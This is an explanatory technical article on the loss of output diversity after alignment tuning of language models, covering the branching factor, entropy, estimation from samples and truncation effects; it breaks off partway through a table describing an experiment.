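# Output diversity loss from alignment tuning: the branching factor, and whether tuning reshapes or selects behaviour

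## How alignment tuning changes a model's answers

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers usually train it first on an enormous body of text, which produces a base model, and then train it further to follow instructions and give answers people like, which produces an aligned model such as ChatGPT. This further training, called alignment tuning, also makes the model's answers more alike. If a user asks an aligned model the same open-ended question twenty times, the answers tend to resemble each other much more closely than twenty answers from the base model would. Researchers call this a loss of output diversity. It matters to anyone who samples a model more than once, such as a writer who wants ten different ideas or an engineer who generates a hundred attempts at a problem and keeps one that works.

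### How a model builds an answer

Language models process text as tokens, each a word or part of one, from a list that developers fix in advance. The list for Llama 2, a family of models that Meta released openly in 2023, has 32,000 tokens (Mohammadi, 2024, *Creativity Has Left the Chat*). Given a prompt, the model computes a score for every token on the list, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one, known as the next-token distribution. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, until it draws a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given everything before it. Because every draw is random, two runs on the same prompt can differ from the first token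 onward.

Users can adjust how the next token is drawn. Temperature, written T, divides every score before the softmax, so a token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T). At T = 1 the distribution is unchanged. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 sharpens them to about 94% and 6%, and a temperature of 2 flattens them to about 67% and 33%. Truncation drops unlikely tokens before the draw. The common version, nucleus or top-p sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability reaches p and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. With p = 0.9 and tokens at 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, it keeps the first three and drops the last.

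Neither setting can much change a distribution that training has already made very sharp. If one token has a probability of 99.9% and a single other token has the rest, even a temperature of 2 only lowers the first token's probability to about 97%.

Entropy measures how sharp or flat a distribution is. The surprise of an outcome with probability p is −ln p, which is large for rare outcomes and zero for outcomes that are certain. Entropy is the average surprise over many draws, H = −Σ p ln p. A fair coin has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.33 nats, and a two-headed coin has zero. Raising e to the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally likely options, which is 2 for the fair coin, about 1.4 for the biased coin and 1 for the two-headed coin. The branching factor, the main measure in the following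 sections, applies the same conversion to the tokens of a whole answer.

### From base model to aligned model

A base model has learned only to predict the next token of existing text. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that the base models of Olmo 3, a family that the Allen Institute for AI released with its training data, were trained on about 6 trillion tokens, then on another 100 billion in a shorter second stage. A base model treats a question as part of a document to continue, so it may produce an answer or, because many web pages are lists of questions, more questions.

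Developers then apply some mixture of four kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they collect prompts with example answers and train the model to imitate the answers, token by token. The training objective is the same as before, but the text is different. Olmo 3's reasoning version was trained on about 2.3 million such examples, all written by two other models.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people comparing pairs of answers. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts which answer people would prefer. They then use a reinforcement learning algorithm, often PPO, to adjust the language model towards answers with a high predicted reward. They usually subtract a KL penalty from this reward. The penalty is a measure of how far the model's distribution has moved from that of a reference model, multiplied by a strength β.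 A small β lets the model move a long way from the reference model if doing so increases the reward.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. It again keeps the model close to a reference model, and β sets how strongly.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human judgement with a program that checks whether a calculation is right or code passes its tests. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of answer that passed. Olmo 3's developers ran SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order, with no KL penalty in the last stage. Other developers combine these steps differently, so the term "aligned model" covers models trained in many different ways.

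### One prompt, many samples

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) clearly illustrates how alignment tuning affects variety. West and Potts compared the base model of Llama 3.1, a later Meta family, with Meta's aligned version, Llama-Instruct, and three versions that the Allen Institute tuned under the name Tulu. One task was to write a four-line poem about coffee. West and Potts print five poems from each of three models, all with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

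All five of Llama-Instruct's coffee poems contain the words "Lifting fog". Three of them open with "Rich aroma fills the air" and the other two with "Steaming cup, aromatic delight". The base model's five include one about adenosine and neurotransmitters, one in which the brew tempts the drinker to add a drop of poison, and a fairly conventional tribute that ends by calling coffee "our dear mistress". Every Llama-Instruct poem about sleep begins with "Softly", while the base model's openings include "Sleep is a temporary death" and "Tip-toe, feet". The amount of repetition evidently depends on the tuning recipe, since the fully tuned Tulu model repeats itself less than Llama-Instruct does, though four of its five coffee poems mention an aroma or something aromatic.

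West and Potts then asked people to compare the poems in pairs, with 720 comparisons over four topics. The base model's poem won for originality on every topic, but never for pleasantness and only once for overall preference. Overall preference correlated with pleasantness (an average rank correlation of 0.34) but hardly at all with originality (−0.08). The study is small, with five poems per model on each topic. But if annotators generally prefer pleasant poems, training on their preferences should produce pleasant poems, and Llama-Instruct's coffee poems roughly fit that description.

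Poems are hard to score, so West and Potts also used tasks with a known ideal distribution. They asked for a random integer from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers from each model. The base models' answers were fairly close to uniform. The aligned models' answers were at least about ten times further from uniform, and Llama-Instruct answered 7 most of the time. Among the aligned models, the version trained with SFT alone was closest to uniform.

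West and Potts also had the models play rock-paper-scissors against a program that could read their probabilities and counter the likeliest move. A perfectly random player would break even. The 70-billion-parameter base model's loss rate was 15 percentage points higher than its win rate, and the gap was 21 points for the SFT version and 50 for Llama-Instruct. In a hide-and-seek game, where the ideal player's net score (wins minus losses) is about 71, the base model scored 51 and Llama-Instruct −38. West and Potts conclude that common alignment recipes weaken abilities the base model had. All their models come from one base family, so the size of the effect might be different in others.

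In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) avoided the noise of counting sampled answers by computing the probability that a model would write each integer from 1 to N and then stop. The distribution became less uniform after tuning in all 15 pairs of base and aligned models tested, which had up to 8 billion parameters. For the range 1 to 30, the entropy of Google's gemma-3-4b fell from the equivalent of about 28.5 equally likely answers to almost exactly one, since the aligned version gives 17 a probability of 0.9996. The smallest change, in SmolLM2-1.7B, was from about 28 to 24. Nucleus truncation barely altered these distributions at temperature 1, so the narrowing comes mainly from the models rather than the sampling settings. A weakness of the comparison is that base and aligned models need different prompt formats. Ansari fixed the position of the answer in both, and little more can be done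 to control for the difference.

Commercial models show the same pattern. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, first released in 2024, returned 7 in 97% of 200 calls when asked for a random integer from 1 to 10. That figure is for direct answers. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) points out that strong recent models can produce reasonably random numbers if they run code or work through a random-number algorithm step by step, but that this takes considerable computation.

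Longer and less artificial answers narrow too. Mohammadi had the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 invent 100 customers each, one at a time, for a marketing exercise. The base model's customers covered all 16 Myers-Briggs personality types and ranged in age from under 10 to nearly 70. The aligned model's customers covered six types, none was younger than 28 or older than 35, and nearly all were women. (The base model was no mirror of a real population either: about 80% of its customers were men.)

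### What the narrowing leaves open

Counting repeats works for random numbers but not for answers of three hundred tokens, because two samples of that length will hardly ever match word for word, even when they make the same points in the same order. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) uses the branching factor to measure the loss of diversity in ordinary text and to find where in an answer it occurs. An aligned model might be a little more predictable at every token, or it might be very predictable in its opening words, with much of the later sameness following from those.

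Tuning may select from the base model's existing behaviour or reshape the model. On the selection view, tuning concentrates probability on behaviour that the base model could already produce. Yang and colleagues hypothesise that tuning does this by steering the model towards stylistic tokens such as "Sure", which lead into predictable continuations that the base model already contained. On the reshaping view, tuning changes what the model knows or can do, or how its uncertainty is organised.

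Experiments with random numbers give some support to both selection and reshaping. West and Potts found that 7 was already the base models' most frequent answer by a small margin, and that tuning exaggerated this preference, which looks like selection. Ansari found cases that look quite different. The base version of gemma-3-4b gave 17 slightly less probability than a uniform choice would, and tuning made it the only answer. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B favoured 17, but tuning nearly eliminated it and put 99.3% on 15. The aligned models also avoid multiples of ten, while the base models do not.

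The base version of gemma-3-4b gave 17 a probability of about 3%, so a defender of the selection view could say that tuning selected an answer that was already there. But the softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a base model could produce any text, and by this reasoning the selection view would be true of any tuning. The view is only worth arguing about if it is limited to, say, behaviour that the base model produces at some workable rate or that a short prompt will bring out.

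Li, Shi and colleagues, in *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024), found that RLHF also makes models worse at predicting the next token of arbitrary documents, the task that base models train on. They propose that RLHF models keep long answers coherent by concentrating probability on "anchor spans", stretches of text that recur across many answers to a prompt. A phrase like "lifting fog" would be an example if it appeared in many answers to the same prompt. The loss of predictive ability would mean that tuning does more than select among the base model's behaviours, but only if the ability is gone and not just hard to reach through the tuned model's habits.

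Whether tuning selects or reshapes behaviour affects what developers can expect it to add. If it only selects, tuning can make a model that answers a question correctly one time in fifty do so nearly every time, which is very useful, but it can't add an ability that the base model lacks altogether. If tuning reshapes the model, it may add more than the base model's abilities suggest, but it may also do deeper damage.

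The distinction between reshaping and selecting also bears on whether lost variety can be recovered without retraining. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o, told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, answered A in all 200 calls, yet gave the right proportions when asked to describe the distribution. This is weak evidence, because the prompt had already stated the proportions. In a stronger test on 100 opinion-poll questions, asking the model once for the spread of the public's answers gave less than half the error of asking it to play 100 different respondents (0.22 against 0.46, measured as the share of probability in the wrong place). So a model can retain information about variety even when its individual answers show hardly any.

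Karouzos and colleagues are more pessimistic, and conclude that changes made when a model is used cannot by themselves restore the lost diversity. Their main evidence is that Olmo 3's reasoning models gave equally uniform answers when the researchers suppressed the written reasoning that normally comes first. This rules out one remedy but not all of them. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) report in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that changing the prompt reliably raises the measured diversity of responses. However, a higher diversity score does not necessarily mean that the prompt has restored the particular variety the base model had.

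## The branching factor: definition and worked examples

Yang and colleagues first posted their work on the branching factor (BF) in June 2025 and later published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. BF is the effective number of next tokens a model chooses among at an average step of an answer. The formula is B = exp(H/N), where H is the entropy of the whole answer and N is its length in tokens.

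### Deriving the formula

A model's possible answers to a prompt form a tree. The prompt is the root, each possible first token is a branch, each possible second token branches from that, and each complete answer is a path from the root to a leaf. With a vocabulary of V tokens and answers of N tokens, the tree has Vᴺ leaves. Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ different 20-token answers. Almost all of them are gibberish with negligible probability, so this count is not a useful measure of variety.

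Yang and colleagues measure the size of the tree by its entropy instead. If P(y) is the probability of a complete answer y, the entropy over complete answers is H = −Σ P(y) ln P(y), and exp(H) is the effective number of answers. If a model has 1,000 equally likely answers, the effective number is 1,000. If one of those answers has 90% of the probability and the other 999 share the rest equally, the effective number is only about 2.8, even though all 1,000 are still possible.

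The real tree has many branches in some places and only one in others. To get a number per token, Yang and colleagues replace it with a balanced tree that has the same effective number of leaves and splits into B branches at every step. This tree has Bᴺ leaves after N steps. Setting Bᴺ equal to the effective number of leaves, exp(H), gives B = exp(H/N). For example, a model with 1,024 effective answers of ten tokens each has a BF of 2, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

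The entropy of a complete answer is also the sum of the entropies of its tokens. The entropy at each position is averaged over everything the model might have written before it, weighted by probability. H/N, the entropy rate, is therefore the average entropy per token. BF is 1 if the next token is certain at every step, and it reaches V only if every token is equally likely at every step.

BF is a geometric mean because the averaging comes before the exponential. An answer with nine equally likely tokens at one step and a single option at the next has a BF of 3, whereas an ordinary average would give 5. Yang and colleagues do use an ordinary average across prompts, computing a BF for each prompt and averaging the results over the dataset. A long answer has too many possible openings to compute H exactly, so researchers estimate it from sampled answers.

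### Two first tokens, and what happens over twenty

Suppose a model opens its answer with one of twelve tokens, each with a probability of 1/12. The surprise of every token is ln 12, so the entropy is 2.48 nats and BF at this step is 12. Now suppose another model opens with "Sure" 95% of the time and "Here" 5% of the time. The surprise is 0.051 for "Sure" and 2.996 for "Here", so the entropy is 0.95 × 0.051 + 0.05 × 2.996, or about 0.199 nats, and BF is exp(0.199), or about 1.22. These BFs are close to the 12 and 1.2 that Yang and colleagues give for a base model and a strongly aligned model at the start of an answer.

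A BF of 1.22 means that the choice is less uncertain than a fair coin flip, which has a BF of 2, but not quite certain. It is not a literal count of the model's options. BF also doesn't account for meaning, so "Sure" and "Certainly" would count as two separate options.

Sampling settings also affect BF, because Yang and colleagues compute entropy after truncation. Their main experiments use a temperature of 1 and nucleus sampling with p = 0.9. In the 95/5 case, "Sure" passes the 90% threshold by itself, so "Here" is dropped and BF becomes exactly 1. With twelve equally likely tokens, eleven are enough to pass 90%, so BF becomes 11. Published BF figures are therefore comparable only if their sampling settings match.

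Small differences in BF produce very large differences in the effective number of answers, because that number is BF raised to the power of the answer's length in tokens. For 20-token answers, a BF of 1.2 gives about 38 effective answers, and a BF of 1.5 gives about 3,300. Halving BF from any starting value divides the effective number of 20-token answers by 2²⁰, or about a million.

The effective number is a poor guide to how often two samples will be identical. Suppose a model makes 20 independent choices, each between two options with probabilities of 95% and 5%. It has about a million possible answers and an effective number of 53. But the most likely answer, which takes the 95% option every time, has a probability of 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Two samples will match about 14% of the time, compared with less than 2% if there were 53 equally likely answers.

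Ecologists face the same problem when they measure species diversity. O'Connor (2013) notes in *Perplexity as branching factor; as Shannon diversity index* that their diversity indexes are also exponentials of entropies, from the Rényi family, which differ in how much weight they give to common outcomes. One index, the reciprocal of the chance that two draws match, would give an effective number of about 7 for the 20-step example, not 53. BF gives more weight to rare answers than this index does. That's reasonable for measuring total uncertainty, but someone who draws five samples hoping for five different ideas may care more about the chance of a match.

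### Whole answers and windows

The entropy of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so researchers can average it over any stretch of the answer. Yang and colleagues track BF through an answer by computing it over five tokens at a time, given the prompt and everything the model has already written. For some comparisons, they instead compute it from the first token up to a chosen length. The two methods can give very different numbers, as the table shows for an invented 20-token answer in which the model has 12 effective options at each of the first five steps and 1.2 at each later step.

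| Tokens | BF within the window | BF from the first token to the end of the window |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 12 | 12 |
| 6–10 | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| 11–15 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| 16–20 | 1.2 | 2.1 |

The BF of the whole answer is 2.1, although no single step has close to 2.1 options. If the answer continued to 200 tokens, with 1.2 options at each additional token, its BF would be about 1.3. Two models with equally varied openings can therefore have different whole-answer BFs just because one writes longer answers. A fair comparison has to use the same positions or the same length for both models.

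The derivation assumes that every answer has N tokens, but real answers stop when the model produces an end marker. In the theory, Yang and colleagues treat a short answer as if end markers filled the remaining positions. These markers are certain, so they add nothing to H, but they do increase N. An answer with two equally likely options at each of ten steps would have a BF of 1.07 if it were padded to 100 positions. In practice, Yang and colleagues divide by each answer's actual length, so the BF in this example is 2, as expected.

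### Different trees with the same branching factor

Yang and colleagues use a simple example to show that models with the same average BF can branch very differently. Two models write two-letter answers using the letters a, b, c and d. The evenly branching model writes a or b with equal probability, then c or d with equal probability. The front-loaded model starts with any of the four letters with equal probability, but only one letter can follow each. Both models have four equally likely answers, so H is ln 4 and BF is the square root of 4, which is 2. The evenly branching model has a BF of 2 at both letters, while the front-loaded model has a BF of 4 at the first letter and 1 at the second.

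If a user fixes the first letter, the evenly branching model can still give two answers, but the front-loaded model can give only one. Tuning the front-loaded model to always start with the same letter would therefore remove all of its variety, without changing how it continues from that letter. A whole-answer BF alone isn't enough to distinguish this loss from a mild narrowing at every step.

Computing BF separately for each position solves the problem in this example, but not in general. Suppose a model starts with a or b with equal probability, then always writes c after a, but writes any of the four letters with equal probability after b. The average entropy at the second letter is half of ln 4, which is ln 2, so this model has a BF of 2 at both positions, like the evenly branching model. Yet half of its answers are "ac", while the evenly branching model gives no answer more than a quarter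 of the time. Similarly, a model that gives a stock answer half the time and something original otherwise could have the same BF at every position as a model whose answers always vary moderately. Yang and colleagues recommend supplementing BF with analyses by position, or with statistics that capture more than an average, when this kind of detail is needed.

### An old measure under a new name

Yang and colleagues offer BF as a way of interpreting perplexity, and explicitly do not claim that BF is a new mathematical quantity. Jelinek and colleagues proposed perplexity in 1977 as a measure of how hard a speech recognition task is. A speech recogniser has to work out which word comes next, so the task is harder when there are more realistic alternatives.

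Jelinek and colleagues used counterexamples to show that neither vocabulary size nor a plain branching factor, the number of words that could come next, measures this difficulty well. Two of the tasks they compared had vocabularies of about 1,000 words. One had a plain branching factor of 1,000 and a perplexity of 21 per word, and the other had a plain branching factor of 35 and a perplexity of 6.4. In the older literature, "branching factor" often means this raw count of options, which perplexity improves on. Yang and colleagues' BF weights the options by their probabilities and is a kind of perplexity.

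Today "perplexity" usually refers to a measure of how well a model predicts text it did not generate. In their standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) illustrate it with a language of three words (red, blue and green). Any word can follow any other, so the plain branching factor is 3. A model gives red a probability of 80% and the other two colours 10% each. On the text "red red red red blue", the product of the probabilities is 0.8⁴ × 0.1, or about 0.041. Perplexity is the fifth root of one over this product, or 1.89. The fifth root makes it a per-word figure, since the text has five words.

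BF doesn't require a test text, because it averages over what the model itself would write. For the colour model, BF is also 1.89, because the model's own output would be 80% red, like the test text. The two measures differ when the text is unlike the model's output. On "blue green blue green red", the same model has a perplexity of about 6.6, which is more than the number of words in the language, but its BF is still 1.89.

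Tuning can therefore move perplexity and BF in opposite directions. Li and colleagues found that RLHF makes models worse at predicting arbitrary documents, which means that perplexity on those documents rises, while the same kind of training generally lowers BF. A model with a low BF, whose own output varies very little, may still predict human writing poorly.

### Why researchers compare ratios

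BF is measured per token, and different model families split text into tokens differently. The choice of unit has a large effect on the result. Jelinek and colleagues calculated perplexity per phone (a single speech sound) as well as per word, and the task with a perplexity of 21 per word had one of only 2.1 per phone. The total uncertainty is the same, but each word's share is spread over several phones.

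BF also depends on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. Suppose a model has about a million effective answers to a prompt, each 20 tokens long, which gives a BF of 2. If a different tokenizer split the same answers into 25 shorter tokens, the answers would be just as varied and H would be unchanged, but BF would fall to exp(H/25), or 1.74. For the same reason, Jurafsky and Martin warn that the perplexities of two models are comparable only if their vocabularies are identical.

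Yang and colleagues give the same warning about BF, but they write that a tokenizer with fewer, longer tokens tends to produce a smaller BF. Their formula implies a larger BF if the answers are equally varied, because H stays the same and N shrinks.

Researchers who compare perplexities often avoid the problem by dividing by the number of characters rather than tokens, a method that *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* describes. Yang and colleagues instead divide the base model's BF by the BF of the aligned model from the same family. A ratio of 3 means that the base model has three times as many effective options per token. Because both models use the same tokenizer, the way it splits text can't explain the gap.

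Yang and colleagues call this ratio "tokenizer-invariant", which is too strong, because the number of tokens is inside the exponential and does not cancel when one BF is divided by another. If a base model has a BF of 4 and its aligned version a BF of 2 for answers of 20 tokens, the ratio is 2. If a different tokenizer cut the same answers into 25 tokens, the BFs would be 3.03 and 1.74, and the ratio would be 1.74. (The ratio of the entropy rates, which are the logarithms of the BFs, would be 2 in both cases.) Elsewhere, Yang and colleagues advise readers to treat differences in the ratio between families as patterns rather than precise comparisons. The BF ratio is good evidence that tuning narrowed a particular base model's output, but a poor basis for ranking model families by how much they narrowed.

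## Estimating the branching factor from samples

BF is exp(H/N), where H is an average over every answer the model could give. Computing H exactly would require running the model on every possible opening of every answer. Even with only two options per step, there are about a million possible openings after twenty tokens.

The entropy of a single step is much easier to compute. Given a particular opening, the model computes the whole next-token distribution, which gives the entropy directly. Researchers therefore sample some answers, measure the entropy at each step, and average the results.

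### The hybrid estimator

Yang and colleagues sample M = 50 answers to each prompt. For a short answer, they compute the exact entropy of the next-token distribution at every step and add up these entropies. For a long answer, they add up the surprise, −ln p, of the tokens the model drew. In both cases they divide the total by the answer's length, average the 50 results, and raise e to that average. They recommend switching methods at a length between 20 and 50 tokens.

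A two-token example shows how the methods compare. Suppose, as before, that a model opens with "Sure" 95% of the time and "Here" 5% of the time. After "Sure" the second token is certain, and after "Here" the model picks one of twelve equally likely tokens. The table does not account for truncation.

| Answer | Probability | Sum of step entropies (nats) | Sum of token surprises (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
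| "Sure" and its fixed second token | 95% | 0.199 | 0.051 |
| "Here" and one of the twelve tokens | 5% in total | 2.683 | 5.481 |
| Weighted average | | 0.323 | 0.323 |

Both methods average to the true entropy, so both give a BF of exp(0.323/2), or about 1.18. But the surprises vary more between sampled answers, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 nats compared with 0.5 for the entropies, so in this example a researcher who uses surprises needs about five times as many samples for the same precision.

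Yang and colleagues accept the extra noise because exact entropy requires a sum over the vocabulary at every step, which takes a lot of memory for long answers. Avoiding this sum is more a convenience than a necessity, because the model has to compute the next-token distribution anyway to draw a token. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) used step entropies throughout for answers of up to 4,000 tokens, with 10,000 answers per model on each task, although it kept only the 100 most likely tokens at each step.

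### Why surprise can stand in for entropy

*Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) proves a theorem that justifies using surprises on long answers. For any tolerance ε, the probability that a generated answer's average surprise per token differs from its average step entropy by more than ε approaches zero as the answer gets longer. Older results of this kind usually assume that the text has some statistical regularity, for example that the same probabilities apply at every position. This theorem doesn't need that assumption, which fails for language models.

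The proof, which Yang and colleagues repeat in a simpler form, tracks the deviation Zₜ at each step t. Zₜ is the surprise of the token drawn minus the entropy of the distribution it came from. Since entropy is the average surprise, Zₜ averages zero whatever the model has written so far. The deviations are therefore like a series of fair bets whose stakes may depend on earlier results.

To see how far the total can stray from zero, square the sum of the deviations and take the average. This produces squared terms, Zₜ², and cross terms, ZᵢZⱼ. If step i comes before step j, Zᵢ is already settled when the model draws token j. Zⱼ averages zero given everything before it, so the product averages zero too, and every cross term vanishes. The variance of the total is then just the sum of the variances at the individual steps. If no step has a variance above some constant C, the variance of the average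 deviation over N steps is at most C/N. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can fall far from its mean, gives

P(|average deviation| ≥ ε) ≤ C/(Nε²),

and the right-hand side shrinks to zero as N grows.

The constant C exists only if token probabilities can't be arbitrarily small. Mudireddy and colleagues assume a minimum, such as 10⁻¹⁰. Nucleus truncation at p = 0.9 guarantees one, because the least likely token it keeps is at least as likely as any token it discards, and together these tokens hold more than 10% of the probability. With Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the least likely token kept must therefore have a probability of at least three in a million.

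The inequality is nearly useless as a practical guarantee. Yang and colleagues suggest 32 as a possible limit on the size of a log-probability, which makes C equal to 64², or 4,096. Guaranteeing a deviation below 0.1 nats with 95% probability would then require an answer more than eight million tokens long. The support for using surprises at 50 tokens comes from experiments instead. Mudireddy and colleagues generated text of up to 10,240 tokens with Llama 3.1 8B and shorter text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and the average surprise consistently stayed within two standard deviations of the average entropy. Yang and colleagues tested the aligned model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on several datasets and found that the spread of the average surprise fell to a practical level within about 20 tokens.

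The theorem applies only to text that the model itself generated. When Mudireddy and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a magazine article, the average surprise was several standard deviations above the average entropy. For an excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland*, which the model had evidently memorised, the average surprise was several standard deviations below the average entropy. The surprise method therefore can't measure BF on human writing or on another model's answers.

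A second limit is that the theorem only links the surprise of an answer to the step entropies of that same answer. It doesn't guarantee that either is close to the average over all answers, which BF requires. Suppose a model gives a long stock answer half the time, with no further choices, and otherwise chooses among four equally likely tokens at every step. One long answer would give a BF of either 1 or 4, although the correct figure is about 2. Yang and colleagues write that the theorem lets them estimate BF more accurately from a single typical answer, which is wrong for a model like this one. Their practice of sampling 50 answers is much safer.

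### Does a small sample underestimate entropy?

Yang and colleagues give two incompatible accounts of the estimator's bias. In their derivation, they correctly describe the sum of step entropies as unbiased, meaning it equals the true entropy on average. But when discussing limitations, they write that a finite sample of answers underestimates entropy because it misses rare, high-entropy answers, and that readers should treat BF figures as lower bounds. Their evidence for the underestimate is an experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, in which the estimated entropy rose steadily as M increased from 4 to 64.

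An average of independent samples can't have this kind of bias. If we divide 64 sampled answers into 16 groups of four, the average of the 16 group averages equals the average of all 64 answers, so groups of four can't be systematically lower. In *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) state more generally that both the sampled surprises and the step entropies are unbiased at any sample size.

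A small sample usually misses rare answers. In the two-token example, four samples have an 81% chance of containing no answer that starts with "Here", and the estimate is then 0.199 nats instead of 0.323. In the other 19% of cases the estimate is too high, by enough to make the estimator correct on average. With 64 samples, the chance of missing "Here" falls to 4%. So if a researcher plotted the estimate against M from a single run, the line would probably rise even though the estimator has no bias. That might explain the result on MMLU, but averaging over many exam questions should have removed most of the effect.

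The experiment may instead have used a different kind of estimator, one that ignores the model's probabilities and counts how often each answer appears. Four samples can contain at most four different answers, so this estimate can't exceed ln 4, or 1.39 nats. With 64 samples the ceiling is ln 64, or 4.16 nats. This kind of estimate rises with M for the reason Yang and colleagues give, but it isn't the estimator they describe. The cause of the rise remains unexplained. Repeating the M = 4 estimate many times with fresh samples would show whether the rise came from noise or from a difference in the calculation.

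The warning that accompanies the experiment is also confused, because the method Yang and colleagues warn against is the same calculation as the one they adopt. They advise against averaging the surprise of sampled tokens on long answers, and say their own method avoids the problem by using the log-probability of the whole answer. But the probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so its negative logarithm is the sum of the token surprises. The calculation's only real weakness was noise, and the theorem is a reason to expect less of it as answers get longer.

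Averaging step entropies usually reduces that noise. Re and colleagues compared the two methods for entropy and six related quantities, using eight pairings of language models. Step-by-step averaging had lower variance in all 56 combinations, equivalent to using 1.01 to 17.3 times as many samples with the other method. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) reports stable estimates of the entropy of the next few tokens from two to four sampled continuations.

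The improvement isn't guaranteed, though. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) claimed in *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* that the same technique never increases the variance of an estimated KL divergence, the quantity behind the KL penalty. Re and colleagues found a counterexample, and in their tests the technique increased the variance on 1.5% of prompts. The technique can also increase the variance of an entropy estimate. If a model's only answers are "ac", "ad" and "bc", each with a probability of one third, every answer has a surprise of ln 3 nats, so a single sample gives the true entropy. The step entropies add up to 1.33 nats for the two answers that start with "a", but 0.64 nats for "bc".

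Two biases remain, and neither makes BF a lower bound. One comes from raising e to a noisy average. The exponential curve gets steeper as it rises, so an overestimate of entropy raises BF by more than an equal underestimate lowers it. In the two-token example, BF estimated from surprises averages 1.24 with four samples, against a true value of 1.18. With 50 samples the excess is less than half a percent. This upward bias shrinks as M grows, so it would make BF estimates fall with more samples. Averaging over prompts doesn't remove it, because every prompt's estimate is biased upward.

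The other bias arises because Yang and colleagues divide each answer's total by its length, and lengths vary. If every answer had the same number of tokens, the two methods would agree on average. Suppose a model answers "No" and stops 10% of the time, and otherwise gives a ten-token answer with no choices after the first token. The step entropies average 0.06 nats per token and the surprises average 0.24, because the unlikely answer is the short one. The hybrid estimator would use exact entropies for answers this short, and the discrepancy shrinks for longer ones. This bias doesn't depend on M, so it can't explain the MMLU result either.

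For whole answers, sampling noise seems small. In one comparison, Yang and colleagues resampled their data 100 times and found that BF varied by only about 0.01. They are more cautious about tracking BF through an answer when BF is very low. For the aligned version of Qwen3-4B, whose BF stays between about 1.1 and 1.4, they warn that noise may have noticeably changed the shape of the BF curve.

### How truncation changes the gap

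More samples can't undo the effect of truncation. In the earlier single-step examples, Yang and colleagues' truncation at p = 0.9 lowers BF from 1.22 to 1 for the 95/5 split and from 12 to 11 for the twelve equal tokens. If the first distribution belongs to an aligned model and the second to its base model, truncation raises the ratio of the base model's BF to the aligned model's from 9.8 to 11.

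With a different base model, truncation could reduce the ratio. Suppose the base model gives ten tokens 9% each, and 1,000 unlikely tokens share the remaining 10%. Its BF is about 22 before truncation and 10 after, so the ratio of its BF to that of the same aligned model falls from 18 to 10. The measured gap therefore depends partly on how much probability each model gives to unlikely tokens, and truncation removes most of the information about that probability.

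Because the cut is a sharp threshold, it can also make a small change in the model look like a complete loss of choice. With two tokens at 89% and 11%, nucleus sampling keeps both, and BF is 1.41. If tuning moves the split to 91% and 9%, it keeps only the first, and BF is 1. Over an answer with twenty 95/5 choices, truncation reduces the effective number of answers from 53 to one.

The published figures still hold for someone who samples at p = 0.9, since that person does get the narrower distribution, but they can mislead researchers who use them to measure how much tuning changed the model itself. The 90% cut can't explain the whole gap, because Cheng and colleagues still found lower BFs after tuning when they kept the 100 most likely tokens instead. But Yang and colleagues report BF only with top-p truncation, so we don't know how much the cut contributes to their ratios.

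Repeating the measurements at p = 1 would remove the truncation, but it would also change the sampled text. Base models would sometimes draw very unlikely tokens and drift into incoherence, which could raise their entropy further. A cleaner check would keep the answers already sampled at p = 0.9 and recompute the entropy of each step over the whole vocabulary. It would have to use step entropies rather than the surprisal of the sampled tokens, because truncated sampling excludes the unlikely tokens. If the ratio between base and aligned models barely changed, truncation would have little to do with the reported gap. A smaller ratio would mean that truncation had exaggerated the effect of tuning by excluding options that aligned models still have, and a larger one would mean that it had excluded more of the base models' variety.

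## Where in an answer the narrowing happens

The gap between base and aligned models is usually widest in the first few tokens of an answer. Yang and colleagues found this by tracking the branching factor in five-token windows. Base models start with many options and lose most of them as the answer goes on, while aligned models have few options from the beginning.

### The experiment

The main comparison covers base and aligned versions of Llama 2 (13 and 70 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion). Yang and colleagues tested them on five tasks at their usual settings (a temperature of 1 and p = 0.9). Within each task they also varied what they call prompt complexity, usually the amount of material in the prompt.

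| Task | What the model has to do | What prompt complexity counts |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answer a multiple-choice exam question | Worked examples in the prompt |
| Cognac | Write about a topic without using certain words | Banned words |
| BBCLatestNews | Continue a news article | Words of the article, in steps of 15 |
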